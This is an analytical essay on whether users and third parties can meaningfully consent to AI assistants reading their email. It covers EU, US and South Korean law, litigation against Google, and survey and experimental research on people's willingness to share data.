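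Consent is freely given if people can refuse without being punished. AI Mode still works for people who connect nothing. Its suggestions will be more generic, but that isn't a punishment, because software can't use a booking it doesn't have access to. Google's bundling of two purposes, personal answers and model training, is harder to defend. Users who want personal answers from AI Mode but don't want Google to train on the resulting summaries have to give up the personal answers too, although Google doesn't need to train a future model to suggest a restaurant.

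Users can disconnect at any time, but doing so does not delete the search history or undo any past training.

Google replies to most of these objections that the feature is off by default and that users choose which apps to connect and can disconnect them later. These controls answer the charge that Google takes data without asking well, and the default setting protects people who never open the settings page. But they don't make the request for consent more specific, and they don't protect people whose emails are in someone else's inbox.

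### Messages from people who agreed to nothing

Suppose a user's sister emails to say that she is leaving her husband, hasn't told their parents, and may need the spare room in June. The user has connected Gmail to an AI assistant and asks it when the parents should visit. The assistant finds the email and suggests July.

In terms of contextual integrity, the sister is the sender, the user is the recipient, and the data is about the state of a marriage. The transmission principle is that the user keeps it private until the sister tells the family herself. Finding a free month for the spare room fits the reason she wrote. If the assistant does that and keeps nothing, the information flow arguably respects her expectations, even though she never imagined software reading the message.

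The flow changes if the company stores a summary, shows it to a reviewer or trains a model on it. Each adds a recipient or a use unrelated to the spare room. The transmission principle also changes, from a confidence between siblings to company terms that the user accepted but the sister never saw.

The email is also about the husband, who neither sent nor received it, so a rule requiring consent from every correspondent would not require his. The rule would also be unworkable, because the user would have to contact everyone who had ever written to them and remove the messages of anyone who refused.

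Limiting the assistant to automated messages, such as bookings, receipts and delivery notices, would be more practical. These messages provide much of what it needs to plan a trip and contain little that was shared in confidence. The assistant would miss the sister's email and might suggest June, but the user already knows about the spare room and can correct the suggestion.

Other people also have little control over what happens to their information later. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, point out that people lose control of personal information once a model has absorbed it, even if they remove the original from the web. Lawyers still disagree about whether information inside a model counts as a copy of personal data. The sister is in a worse position than someone whose details appear on a website, because she can't search the user's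 inbox to see what is there.

### European law

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so the user can generally read, file and search the sister's email without following the regulation's rules. The company that provides the assistant has no such exemption, and four of the GDPR's articles matter most for it.

Article 5 of the GDPR sets principles that apply even when a user has consented. Purpose limitation means that a company must collect data for specified purposes and not use it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation means that the company must limit the data to what those purposes require. A company could argue that it has to search a whole mailbox to find one booking, but it would have more trouble arguing that it needs to keep the other emails it opened.

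Article 6 requires every use of personal data to have at least one of six legal grounds, including consent. Another ground, legitimate interests, allows a company to use data without consent if it has a good reason and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Since the sister has not consented, a company would probably rely on this ground to use her email. It would have a better case for using the email to find a free month than for using it to train a commercial model.

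Under Article 7, a company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and must keep the request distinct from other matters. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, which is doubtful if a user connects an app with one click but has to disconnect it and then delete a history to withdraw completely. Courts must also consider whether a company made a service conditional on consent to data uses the service doesn't need. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that users must be free to refuse such uses individually without giving up the whole service, although the company may charge an appropriate fee for the alternative if necessary. AI Mode's bundling of personal answers with training looks vulnerable under that reasoning.

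Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several other subjects unless an exception applies. Explicit consent from the person concerned is an exception, but a company's legitimate interests are not. So the friend's message about coeliac disease is legally harder to use than the sister's message about her marriage, though the sister may have more to lose. The Court of Justice has also held that data can fall under Article 9 if it reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, which would cover many of an assistant's inferences.

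Taken literally, this rule would cause problems for ordinary email too, since every provider stores messages about other people's illnesses. A regulator would probably treat storing an email for its recipient differently from mining it to build a profile. The GDPR doesn't specify exactly where using an email to answer a question falls between the two.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) adds a rule for gatekeepers, the very large platforms that the European Commission has designated. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or use that data in those services, unless it has given the user a specific choice and the user has given consent that meets the GDPR's standard. The gatekeeper can't rely on legitimate interests or a contract instead. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose only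 once a year.

The Commission designated Google Search in 2023 and decided not to designate Gmail. The rule still applies to connecting the two, because only one has to be designated. Under the DMA's explanatory notes, people who refuse consent should not get a worse service unless the missing data is the direct cause. Google could therefore give them a generic list of restaurants but could not make them use a weaker model.

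These rules don't prohibit an assistant from reading email. A version that let users choose separately whether their data is used for answers, training and advertising, and that kept the data only briefly, would fit the rules much better than the one Google sells elsewhere. Other people's sensitive data would still be a problem.

### Why Google has left Europe out

When Google expanded Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app on 14 April 2026, it left out the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026). Google's own page still listed those exclusions in September and had added Nigeria. Google has treated its related features similarly:

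| Feature | Expansion in 2026 | Places left out |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app | April | EEA, Switzerland, UK; Nigeria also listed by September |
| Personal Intelligence in AI Mode | May | Much of Europe |
| Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks | July | EEA, Switzerland, UK, Nigeria |
| Gemini Tasks, the later version of Spark | December | Europe |

Google has not explained the gap. TNW's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026) reported in September that Google had given no reason for withholding Spark, and Android Authority's report on the April expansion doesn't include one for Personal Intelligence. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, gives privacy regulations as the likely reason for Europe's absence when Tasks launched in 184 more markets. Woodward said of Tasks that Google was "hoping to enable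 it for Europe next", but gave no date.

Privacy law is a plausible reason. Switzerland and the UK are outside the DMA but have data protection laws close to the GDPR, so the list matches privacy law better than it matches competition law. But companies often launch products across Europe as a single region, and many countries with strict privacy laws are not on the list. Meta, which is bringing Muse to the EU this month, evidently believes it can offer such a product there legally.

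Competition law has kept at least one rival assistant out of the EU. Apple's rebuilt Siri will not launch there with iOS 27, the current iPhone software. TNW reports that Apple blames the Commission's demand that competing assistants get the same access to the phone as Siri. The Commission rejected Apple's proposals, including an 18-month rollout. Under a settlement with the Commission, Google must let competing assistants on Android offer comparable functionality by July 2027. If Google doesn't sell an assistant in Europe, competitors there have less to demand parity with, so Google may have a reason to wait that has little to do with privacy. Without a statement from Google, the evidence doesn't show whether competition or privacy matters more.

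### The digital omnibus

European law may soon become more permissive about training AI on personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act to reduce companies' costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal would not amend the DMA, so Google would still need consent to combine Gmail with Search.

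One proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that some data that could be used to identify somebody would no longer count as personal. This could have mattered for the answers that Google disconnects from an account before outside reviewers see them. The member states rejected the proposal when they agreed their position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition but would allow some use of sensitive data to train AI, with safeguards.

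The member states would also let companies train AI on personal data under legitimate interests, as long as people can object. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, calls this legal basis shaky. Users of an assistant would have to opt out instead of choosing whether to opt in. The sister would also have a right to object, but she has no way of knowing that her data is being used.

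These changes are not yet law. Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, and that the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027. The member states and Parliament can start negotiating only after that.

### The United States

Americans rely mainly on state privacy laws and on wiretap laws written for telephones. California's Consumer Privacy Act classes the contents of email as sensitive information unless the business is the intended recipient. Residents can tell a company to limit its use of such information to what they would reasonably expect from the service. They have to opt out, whereas the GDPR requires a company to have a legal ground before it processes personal data. Individuals can sue under the Act only over certain data breaches, so the state must enforce the rest.

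Maryland's newer law is stricter. It lets a company process sensitive data, including health data, only when strictly necessary for a product the person concerned requested. On a literal reading, the user's request for a restaurant would not cover the friend's diagnosis, because the friend requested nothing.

Private lawsuits more often use wiretap law. The federal Wiretap Act generally allows an interception if one party to the communication agrees, so the user's consent would be enough. California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) of 1967 requires everyone's consent and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. It may not help the friend and the sister, though, because the relevant section covers reading messages in transit, and an assistant usually searches emails that arrived long ago.

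People without Gmail accounts have sued Google over its scanning of emails they sent to Gmail users. In 2013, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a case about Google's scanning of emails for advertising, and did not accept that these people had consented by writing to someone with a Gmail account. The judge later declined to let the case go ahead as a class action, partly because different people had known different things about the scanning. Such differences make it difficult to litigate consent on behalf of millions of people, and also to obtain it from them.

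California courts have also had to decide whether an AI tool is a separate listener or an extension of the person using it, like a tape recorder. In *Ambriz v. Google* in February 2025, a federal court ruled that an AI voice product can count as a third party if its provider has the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that another judge took the same approach in August. Under this test, a company that reserves the right to train on calls could be an eavesdropper even if it never trains on them.

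Even if personal data improves an assistant's answers, users may not have consented to its use. That is the issue in *Thele v. Google*, the main case about Gemini and Gmail. The plaintiffs allege that in October 2025 Google switched on Gemini's "smart features" for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts without consent, according to National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025). Their claim concerns features inside those services, not the separate connection between Gmail and Search, which users have to turn on themselves. Google denies wrongdoing.

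Judge Noel Wise dismissed the complaint on 7 July 2026. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes the ruling that the plaintiffs "have not alleged that their own data has been impacted by Gemini tracking". To sue in federal court, people must show a concrete injury, and listing what Gemini could have read was not enough. The ability to use data may therefore make a company a third party under CIPA without giving anyone standing to sue it.

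Wen explains on the blog Inside Class Actions that the judge also refused to consider an order against future tracking, because the plaintiffs could remove the risk by turning the feature off. This gives legal weight to the companies' usual reply that users can opt out, but that reply would be much less convincing against someone who has never had a Gmail account but emails people who do, since they can't change their correspondents' settings.

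Judge Wise allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, and MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported in August that they had done so. They still argue that Google turned the feature on by default while presenting it as opt-in. Their main difficulty is finding evidence, because Gemini can read an email without leaving any sign that its owner would notice. The judge mentioned targeted advertisements and personalised suggestions as examples of what was missing.

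A related case has gone better for users. In *Calhoun v. Google*, Chrome users object to data the browser sent to Google. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Google's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) considered six claims that the court had earlier set aside and allowed four to proceed. These included one under the federal Wiretap Act, because Google had not shown at this early stage that users had consented, according to Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026). In 2024, the appeals court in the same case said that consent depends on what a reasonable user would understand from a company's disclosures. A help page that explains everything may therefore not be enough to establish consent if the product's settings give a different impression.

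### South Korea's separate consents

South Korea regulates consent forms in more detail than Europe or the United States. Its Personal Information Protection Act requires companies to ask separately about each matter that needs consent. Companies must make clear which items are optional, and they can't deny service to people who refuse those. Sensitive data needs its own consent. If using data for answers, training and advertising each required consent, a single button covering all three would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

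In 2022 South Korea's regulator fined Google 69.2 billion won and Meta 30.8 billion for collecting people's activity on other websites and apps for advertising without proper consent. Google had preselected "agree" at sign-up and put the other choices behind a "more options" link. The regulator found that more than 82% of Korean users had left the setting on. A Seoul court upheld the fines in January 2025.

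Yet Google's list of places without Personal Intelligence does not include South Korea, which Simons names among the first six countries to get Gemini Tasks. Strict consent rules don't by themselves keep such products out of a country. They also don't guarantee compliance, since Google had been using the form for years before the 2022 fines.

### Consent and competition

A consent requirement can restrain a company that already holds personal data, or protect it from competitors that don't. Google already stores a Gmail user's email and needs permission only to use it in a new way. OpenAI needs permission and a copy of the email, and has to persuade the user to trust a second company. If the law required consent only when data left a company, Google would have a large advantage.

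Article 5(2) of the DMA reduces that advantage by requiring Google to ask users before it moves their data between its own services. The rule applies only to gatekeepers, so it doesn't bind small competitors. The GDPR, however, applies to almost everyone, and compliance can be harder for a start-up to afford than for Google.

Some evidence suggests that general privacy rules favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. But the increase did not come from websites' consent requests, and the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018. The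 study therefore suggests that companies facing legal uncertainty prefer big suppliers, but it is weaker evidence on whether asking users for permission protects an incumbent.

Google's competitors also depend on the terms it sets for access to Gmail. ChatGPT can already read Gmail, but Google's rules for developers appear to limit their training on that email more than Google limits training by its own Search services. Those limits protect users' privacy and also leave Google with training data that its competitors lack.

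The DMA is meant to correct such imbalances by giving users a right to move their data. A gatekeeper must give the user, and any company the user authorises, free and continuous access to the data from a designated service. This covers a person's Google search history but not their Gmail, because Gmail is not designated. Extending the right to email would help other assistants compete with Gemini, but it would also let more companies receive the sister's email, again with only the user's permission.

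## Whether people will share their data

The law can require a company to ask before its assistant reads someone's email, but users decide whether to agree. Researchers can measure stated willingness by asking people what they would share, or revealed willingness by observing what they share when they have a real choice. The two often differ. Most people in the main survey on the subject said they would not give a chatbot access to their email, yet many people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else.

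### What people say about email access

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Participants rated how willing they would be to give chatbots access to four kinds of data, on a 100-point scale where 50 was neutral. One set of questions offered more personalised answers in return, and another offered a premium subscription, which the researchers described as worth $200 a month.

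| Data | For more personalised answers | For the premium subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Participants' willingness to share was above neutral only for chat history, which a chatbot company usually has already. They rated their chatbot conversations as more sensitive than their emails, so their willingness to share didn't follow how sensitive they considered the data. They may have objected more to information moving from one setting to another than to a company knowing private things, as the theory of contextual integrity would predict.

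The paper says that participants "uniformly" rejected sharing emails, search history and device access, but they did not all agree. Scores for sharing email in exchange for the subscription averaged 24.7, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 32.1. If nobody had scored above 50, the standard deviation could have been at most about 25. At least 8% of participants must therefore have leaned towards sharing their email, and the true share could be considerably higher.

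Tran and colleagues conclude that $200 of value is not enough to buy unrestricted access to people's data. But a subscription that costs $200 isn't worth $200 to everyone. About 72% of participants had free accounts and only 2% paid for ChatGPT Pro, the plan the offer resembled. Offering cash would have been a better test. The researchers added the willingness questions after registering their study plan, so these results are more exploratory than the rest.

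### Consent, anonymity and the recipient

Each participant also rated how appropriate it was for someone to share their ChatGPT conversations in each of 30 short scenarios. The researchers randomly varied seven details of the scenarios, including the recipient, the purpose and whether anyone had asked for consent.

The rating did not measurably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital, a university researcher, an insurance company or a big technology company. Consent and anonymity had small effects. Collecting the data without telling people lowered the rating by 4.2 points compared with asking them first. Leaving the conversations unanonymised lowered it by 1.4 points, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.0.

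Even with all these protections, sharing with a hospital to improve people's experience of AI scored only about 41, which is below neutral. Telling people about the collection scored almost the same as asking for their consent. The participants evidently disliked secrecy, but this result is weak evidence that they valued the chance to refuse.

The recipient had no effect, which is surprising because it is one of the five parameters of contextual integrity. Participants may have seen every recipient on the list as equally inappropriate, because all of them were outsiders to the conversation. They may also have stopped reading closely, since they had to judge 30 similar paragraphs with seven changing details.

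An earlier experiment had a similar result. In October 2023, 240 people saw a fictional app that gave sleep advice (Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*). Each person read that a human expert, an AI with understandable reasoning, or an opaque AI would process their health data. Willingness to share did not differ significantly between the three groups. People who generally trusted AI were more willing to share, especially with the understandable system, while general privacy concerns had no significant effect. With only about 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Still, it gives little support to the idea that people will share more if a company explains how its AI works.

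### Telling an assistant and being observed by it

People are more comfortable with personalisation when they supply the information themselves. After the *PRISM-X* experiment, Kirk and colleagues asked its 530 participants about six ways for an AI to learn about them. Participants rated each method on whether it would make the AI more useful, leave them in control and feel comfortable. The table shows estimated averages on a 100-point scale.

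| How the AI learns about the user | Useful | Leaves me in control | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| The user's ratings of its answers | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| Full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Age, gender, education and similar facts | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, by camera | 41 | 34 | 32 |

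Participants thought chat history would be nearly as useful as their own ratings but felt it would give them much less control. This is awkward for Google because reading someone's email is closer to reading their chat history than to following their written instructions. But email wasn't one of the six methods, so the survey doesn't show where it would rank.

Half of the participants asked for personalised guidance when they described their ideal AI in 2025, up from 42% in 2023. But when Kirk and colleagues asked what they would pay for a hypothetical weekly subscription, they offered only about 10 cents more for the model adapted to them than for the one trained on everybody's ratings, a difference that could be due to chance.

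The participants had just spent most of an hour rating AI answers, which may have made that method seem more natural. They had also returned for a second study about AI after two years, so they were probably more comfortable with AI than most people. That could raise all the scores, but it doesn't easily explain why they preferred written instructions to observation.

### Permission for a particular task

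In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 203 American adults train an imaginary personal assistant by deciding which pieces of data it could use for particular tasks, such as planning a trip. These requests were narrower than asking for access to "my email". Participants could choose to always share each piece, never share it, or share or withhold it this time and have the assistant ask again.

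| Area and tool | Always share | Share, but ask next time | Withhold, but ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment: Apple Music | 68.3% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Travel: calendar | 43.9% | 43.9% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| Travel: email | 34.4% | 50.8% | 9.0% | 5.7% |
| Work: email | 27.7% | 53.6% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Finance: banking | 24.8% | 50.6% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| Travel: cloud drive | 17.8% | 56.3% | 9.6% | 16.4% |

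When the assistant used email for travel, participants agreed to share the necessary data 85% of the time. This is compatible with the score of 16.6 in the survey by Tran and colleagues, because sharing a few items for a trip is very different from opening a whole mailbox. The contrast suggests that many people who object to unlimited access would accept limited access for a purpose they understand.

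For email, participants most often chose to share the data but be asked again next time. Google's connection to Gmail instead gives continuing access after one click. Participants gave the cloud drive the fewest permanent permissions of any travel tool because the assistant used it to fetch documents such as passport scans. They usually allowed this when the trip required it, but did not want the assistant to do it automatically.

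Participants were less careful about whether the assistant needed the data. A quarter of Wu and colleagues' permission questions involved data that the task did not require. Only 3% of participants never shared unnecessary data, and nobody made the right decision every time. Participants shared unnecessary items 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the items were necessary, and 38% of the time when they recognised that they were not.

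Participants also withheld some data that the assistant needed. They refused to share a child's name 65% of the time, passport information 54% of the time and a social security number 46% of the time. Wu and colleagues point out that a made-up name would sometimes work just as well. For example, an assistant planning a family holiday may need a child's age, but it can look for restaurants without the child's name.

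Asking permission for each task is therefore better than asking once for everything, but it relies on people to judge what a task requires, which they often do badly. To spare users frequent requests, Wu and colleagues built a system that predicts a user's decisions from that user's earlier choices and those of similar people. It was right 94.4% of the time when it was most confident and 85.1% of the time overall, which means about one decision in seven was wrong. Because it learns from what people allow, it would also learn to share unnecessary data for users who tend to do so.

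### What an assistant may tell other people

People also have opinions about which information an assistant passes on after reading it. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 169 American adults situations in which someone shares private information in a message or post. Each participant took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. Some imagined that the sender had written the message, and others that the sender's AI assistant would send it automatically.

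Participants judged nine versions of the message for each situation, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identification. In one example, the vaguest version says that "a friend of mine" is settling into a healthier routine. The most revealing version names Emily, the park where she jogs and the support group she attends, and says that she has started therapy.

*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the same participants' answers, reports that people accepted 73.8% of the vague and anonymous messages but only 29.2% of the detailed messages that named someone. Using an AI assistant did not significantly lower acceptance overall, but it made participants less tolerant of names and other identifying details.

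In the case of the friend with coeliac disease, an assistant could tell the holiday party that it chose somewhere with a gluten-free menu, without naming her or mentioning a diagnosis. The results suggest that more people would accept this, although in a party of five everyone may guess who the message is about.

On average, people who imagined that the information was about them were no stricter about sharing it than people who imagined sending it. This offers some reassurance about leaving the decision to users, who may be roughly as protective of a friend as the friend would be. But a user may still share something that a more private friend would not. Two people in the same role and situation agreed on only 59% of the messages, compared with about half expected by chance.

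These individual differences were also hard for AI models to predict. Given a participant's decisions in six earlier situations, GPT-5.4 predicted the next ones correctly 72.5% of the time. Newer models may do better, but if an assistant misjudges a friend's wishes, it can't take back the message it sent.

The researchers chose situations that broke ordinary privacy norms, so people would probably accept everyday messages more often. The study doesn't cover whether people would let the assistant read their messages.

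### National polls

Many Americans use AI even though they expect it to be bad for their privacy. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of US adults now use AI chatbots, including roughly a quarter who do so daily. In the same February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and only 3% thought it would make it more secure. At least a fifth of adults must therefore both use chatbots and expect AI to make their information less secure.

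In late June, YouGov surveyed 1,126 adults on a question closer to email access. Of those, 28% said they would definitely or probably let AI handle their phone calls and messages and reply for them without human oversight. That was one of the highest figures for any task in the poll, level with negotiating a major purchase. The share willing to let AI only read their messages could be higher, because some people might allow that but want to approve the replies.

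Parents were more open to AI reading their child's messages. Nearly half (46%) would definitely or probably let it monitor their child's phone and messages and alert them to problems, as would 71% of parents who use AI at least daily. The comparison with the 28% is rough because the tasks differ and parents are not a cross-section of the public. A parent who gives permission also gives the AI access to messages from the child's friends.

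Many people have already told chatbots sensitive things. In the YouGov survey, 13% of adults, and 23% of those under 30, had confided a problem or secret to a chatbot that they had told nobody else. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that a third of AI users tell chatbots things they keep from other people. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and benefits from attention to the issue, but its higher figure is plausible. If half of adults use chatbots, YouGov's 13% of all adults is about 26% of users.

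### The privacy paradox

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how much they share. The ChatGPT users surveyed by Tran and colleagues seem to be a good example. They doubted that their conversations would stay private, and 82% considered them sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35% had discussed their personal finances.

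People can share information they consider sensitive without much contradiction. They tell doctors about embarrassing symptoms because they want help, and someone may similarly decide that advice about debt is worth the risk of telling a chatbot about it. It would be more puzzling if people who said they valued privacy gave it up for almost nothing.

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), by Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein, reports an experiment on what people would give up for privacy. The researchers offered gift cards to shoppers at a mall in Pittsburgh. One card was worth $10 and was anonymous. The other was worth $12, but the researchers could link purchases made with it to the shopper's name. Some shoppers started with one card and could exchange it for the other, while the rest chose between the two.

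| How the researchers presented the cards | Shoppers who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Started with the $10 card, could exchange it | 52.1% |
| Free choice, $10 card listed first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, $12 card listed first | 26.7% |
| Started with the $12 card, could exchange it | 9.7% |

All four groups chose between anonymity and $2, but those who started with anonymity were five times as likely to end up with it as those who would have had to pay for it. Even the order of the cards seemed to matter. So neither the half in the first row nor the 10% in the last is a reliable measure of how many shoppers valued privacy at $2.

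Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker reported a larger experiment in *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017). In 2014, undergraduates at MIT could claim $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 of them took part. The researchers asked the students for their friends' email addresses and offered half the students a pizza to share with those friends. Students offered pizza were less likely to protect their friends by entering false addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy.

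The students also chose a digital wallet, and the wallets differed in how well they hid transactions from the public, the provider and the government. Many students picked one near the top of the list, even when a wallet further down suited their stated preferences better. Students who read reassuring but largely irrelevant information about encryption were then less likely to take steps to avoid surveillance.

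Of these experiments, the pizza one is the best evidence for the view that people care much less about privacy than they say, because the students understood the request and a small reward changed what they did. But an email address is much less private than the contents of a mailbox, and the friends stood to get some of the pizza.

Defaults, effort and poor information explain the other results, since all three can lead people to share data without wanting to. The shoppers tended to keep the card they started with, the students avoided comparing a list of wallets, and some of them became less cautious after reading irrelevant reassurance. Most South Korean users left Google's preselected "agree" in place, which is little evidence of how many would have chosen it themselves.

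On this explanation, people care about privacy, but not enough to study every settings page. This fits the evidence better than the claim that they don't care at all. It also means a company can greatly increase sharing by changing how it asks, without making its product more useful.

Part of the gap may also come from comparing general attitudes with specific choices. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) used the answers of 1,000 people from five studies, including those by Tran and Wu, to test whether AI models could predict what each person would share. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time when it had information about the person. Stated privacy attitudes on their own were often not the best predictor. But most of the "behaviour" the models had to predict was answers to other survey questions. People's general views can therefore be a poor guide to their specific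 answers even when they aren't sharing any real data.

### Apple's prompt and the missing denominator

Apple's tracking prompt removes some of these difficulties. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. Allowing and refusing each take one tap, and neither is selected in advance. Before that, apps could track anyone who had not changed a setting, and most people had not.

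In the first year or so, analytics firms' estimates of how many people agreed ranged from about a fifth to almost a half. Much of the difference came from whether firms counted people who had set their phones to refuse all such requests. These people never see the prompt, and leaving them out makes the acceptance rate look higher. Even on the higher estimates, most people refused once refusing became as easy as agreeing.

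People would probably be more willing to connect their email to an assistant than to accept tracking, because the assistant could then do things like find their hotel booking, while tracking mainly helps advertisers. Apple also chose the word "track" for its prompt, which is unlikely to encourage people to agree. On the other hand, a mailbox contains far more than a list of apps and websites. So the prompt shows that asking a plain question can produce a very different result from a default setting, but we can't use it to predict how many people would connect Gmail.

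The best evidence of whether people will share their data would be the proportion who connect an account after an assistant invites them to. AI Mode's user total doesn't measure this, because it includes people who haven't connected anything. The number of connected accounts wouldn't be enough either, unless we also knew how many people had the option.

Suppose 100 million people could connect their email, 60 million of them see an invitation, 15 million accept, and 9 million are still connected three months later. A company could truthfully report that 25% of invited users accepted, that 15% of eligible users connected at some point, or that 9% of eligible users remained connected. The last figure may be the most informative, because those users have had time to find out whether the answers improve and whether the access bothers them.

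The true rate matters for product design as well as for privacy. If most invited users connected and stayed connected, the survey by Tran and colleagues would be a poor predictor of real decisions. If only a few per cent did, most people would not benefit from personal data, however much it improves answers, and companies would do better to improve what an assistant can do with a couple of sentences from the user.

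### Hypothetical answers and real clicks

Surveys may underestimate how much data people will share because people can imagine the risk more easily than the benefit. Someone asked about giving a chatbot access to their email may think of bank letters and old arguments. The same person may connect the account in seconds when they are at an airport and can't find a booking reference. Refusing also takes no effort in a survey, but at the airport it means searching the mailbox by hand.

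The order of the questions can also make people more cautious. Tran and colleagues asked participants about their privacy concerns immediately before asking what they would share. Wu and colleagues deliberately did something similar, citing earlier research that questions about privacy make people more careful. They hoped this would bring answers closer to real decisions, but a real invitation to connect Gmail is more likely to start by mentioning holiday plans than by asking about privacy.

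Hypothetical questions can also overestimate how much people will share. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues did not hand over real passport numbers, so they risked nothing by saying they would share. They were also judging an imaginary assistant that works perfectly, whereas a real one may misread a booking or recommend a café for every meal in Rome. People who would agree in principle might disconnect their data after a week of such mistakes.

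Real clicks, by contrast, can overstate what people consented to. Users may connect an account to find one booking and then forget it is connected, or accept a bundle of uses because they want only one. Others may feel they had no choice. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* quotes interviews and comments in which some people describe AI in search and email as something companies forced on them. One wrote, "I have no option to not use it". Usage figures would still include that person among users of AI search.

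Not connecting is also ambiguous. Many people never open the relevant settings page, and the gift-card experiment suggests that people tend to keep the option they start with, which for an opt-in feature means staying disconnected. A low connection rate could therefore reflect inertia as much as objection. If people were connected by default, a high rate would be similarly weak evidence of approval.

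A company could separate these explanations by randomly varying the invitation. It could ask some users to connect their whole mailbox, some to share only travel bookings, and some to approve each email as the assistant needs it. Every invitation would have equally prominent yes and no buttons. A month later, the company could ask everyone who accepted what they thought they had agreed to. If many more people accepted the narrower requests, that would suggest people had refused mainly because of how much the company asked for. If those who shared a whole mailbox were surprised to learn what the assistant could read, their click on "yes" would be poor evidence of consent.
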